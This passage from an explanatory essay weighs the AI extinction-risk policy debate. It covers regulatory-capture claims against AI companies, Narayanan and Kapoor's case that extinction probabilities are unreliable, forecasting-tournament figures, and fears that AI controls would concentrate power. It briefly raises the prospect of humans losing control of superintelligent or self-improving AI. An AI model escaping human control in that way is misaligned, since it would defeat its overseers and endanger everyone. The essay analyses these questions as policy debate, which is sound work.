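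Critics also accuse the companies of *regulatory capture*, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they regulate. In 2023, LeCun accused the leading companies of wanting strict rules that would shut out open models. Gebru, in her October interview with Democracy Now!, accused them of wanting to police themselves and avoid liability under existing law. If LeCun is right, the companies should support demanding legislation, whereas if Gebru is right, they should support promises that nobody can enforce.

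The companies' behavior fits Gebru's version better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in AI development, and later that month Amodei, Musk and other technology executives signed the voluntary standards at the White House. Goodman quotes Trump as saying at the signing that America was leading in AI and would "keep it that way", which does not sound like support for a slowdown.

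In a slowdown, AI companies would have to delay products while paying for data centers they had already ordered, and rivals that ignored the slowdown could catch up. A slowdown that bound everyone would hurt the leading companies less, because it would preserve their lead. A company that only calls for a slowdown gives up almost nothing. We can judge whether it is sincere by whether it supports a binding rule, with penalties, that would delay its own next model, and whether it still supports the rule once legislators have written the details.

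A company that failed this test might still be telling the truth about the danger. Its self-interest would be a good reason to seek evidence from people it doesn't pay, but not to assume that their evidence will be reassuring.

### Numbers without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that people who say there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity can't have calculated it, even though the number makes it sound as if they have. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for the risk of extinction from AI.

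One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a *reference class*. People have proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI, including the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

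Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a reliable model. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. No comparable model exists for how AI companies and governments behave. Some forecasters model when AI might reach human ability, for example by comparing its computing power with the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such models rest on shaky assumptions and don't address loss of control.

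That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who are trained and practiced at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
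|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, at least a hundred times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for being persuasive.

A good forecasting record gives us very little reason to trust someone's estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. But their forecasts differ only for the 1% of events that are less likely than that, and this barely affects their scores. With a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

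That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would probably be enough, but nobody has made that many either, so the objection still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

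The best reply is that a government has to decide anyway, and doing nothing treats the danger as too small to justify the cost of acting. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. Suppose a rule costs $80 billion, and a government values each of the world's eight billion lives at $10 million. If the rule removed 1% of the extinction risk, it would be worth the money as long as the risk without the rule was above one in 10,000. The median superforecaster's estimate, 0.38%, is 38 times that. A government can therefore sometimes decide without choosing between 0.38% and 12%.

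Narayanan and Kapoor share this worry. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. When the stakes are large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any policy. Their better answer is to question the 1% in the example. They think restricting AI could *increase* the danger, in which case a higher probability of extinction would strengthen the case against the rule.

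But they can't be very sure of that either. In a comment on the essay in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter, Aryeh Englander questioned how they could confidently say that restrictions were likely to raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the danger is negligible, but he also wanted them to help if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle is attractive, but democracies don't always follow it. For example, drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. People who fear extinction can argue that powerful AI should be treated the same way.

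*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability estimates because they make forecasters accountable for being wrong. This works for predictions that can soon be checked, but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to check. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI's economic effects can be useful. Even for extinction, people can compare an estimate of "3%" with their own view, whereas "a serious risk" could mean almost anything. "Optimist" is also vague: Lina Khan called herself one when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission because her p(doom) was only 15%.

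### Powers that outlast the fear

Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth complaint is the most serious because it involves the same kind of danger that people are warning about. To stop anyone from building a superintelligence, governments would have to concentrate power over AI. If the fear is mistaken, they will have needlessly given that power to themselves or a few companies, and made society less able to resist its abuse.

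In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that modest controls would lead to harsher ones. As training a model gets cheaper, more people can do it, and a government that wants to stop them has to watch more people. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or prevent researchers from moving to another country. They also expect other powerful technologies to follow AI, so the controls could become permanent.

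Their historical examples only partly support them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have outlawed sharing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Fear had led to a bad proposal, but ordinary politics fixed it, and the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Dynamite is a better example for them, because terrorists' use of it helped lead to expanded FBI surveillance.

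Someone who fears extinction also need not support central control. They could instead support liability for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of accidents, none of which restricts who may build a model. Narayanan and Kapoor favor several such measures. In the United States, voluntary standards followed the warnings of September 2026 and gave the government hardly any new power.

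The disagreement is sharper if these measures would be too slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and will become capable enough to make their reassurances irrelevant. If so, a government that waited for clear evidence might not get another chance to act. Supporters of restrictions sometimes add that a mistaken law, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

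That comparison is too simple, because a government that controlled the most powerful AI might be able to prevent its own removal, which would make its mistake permanent too. Both sides are trying to avoid an irreversible outcome, so neither can win the argument just by pointing out how terrible the outcome it fears would be. They have to compare how likely each outcome is, which requires the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

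Legislators could reduce the danger by making any emergency powers expire unless they voted to renew them, but they would also need to be willing to let the powers lapse. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, and then made most of them permanent.
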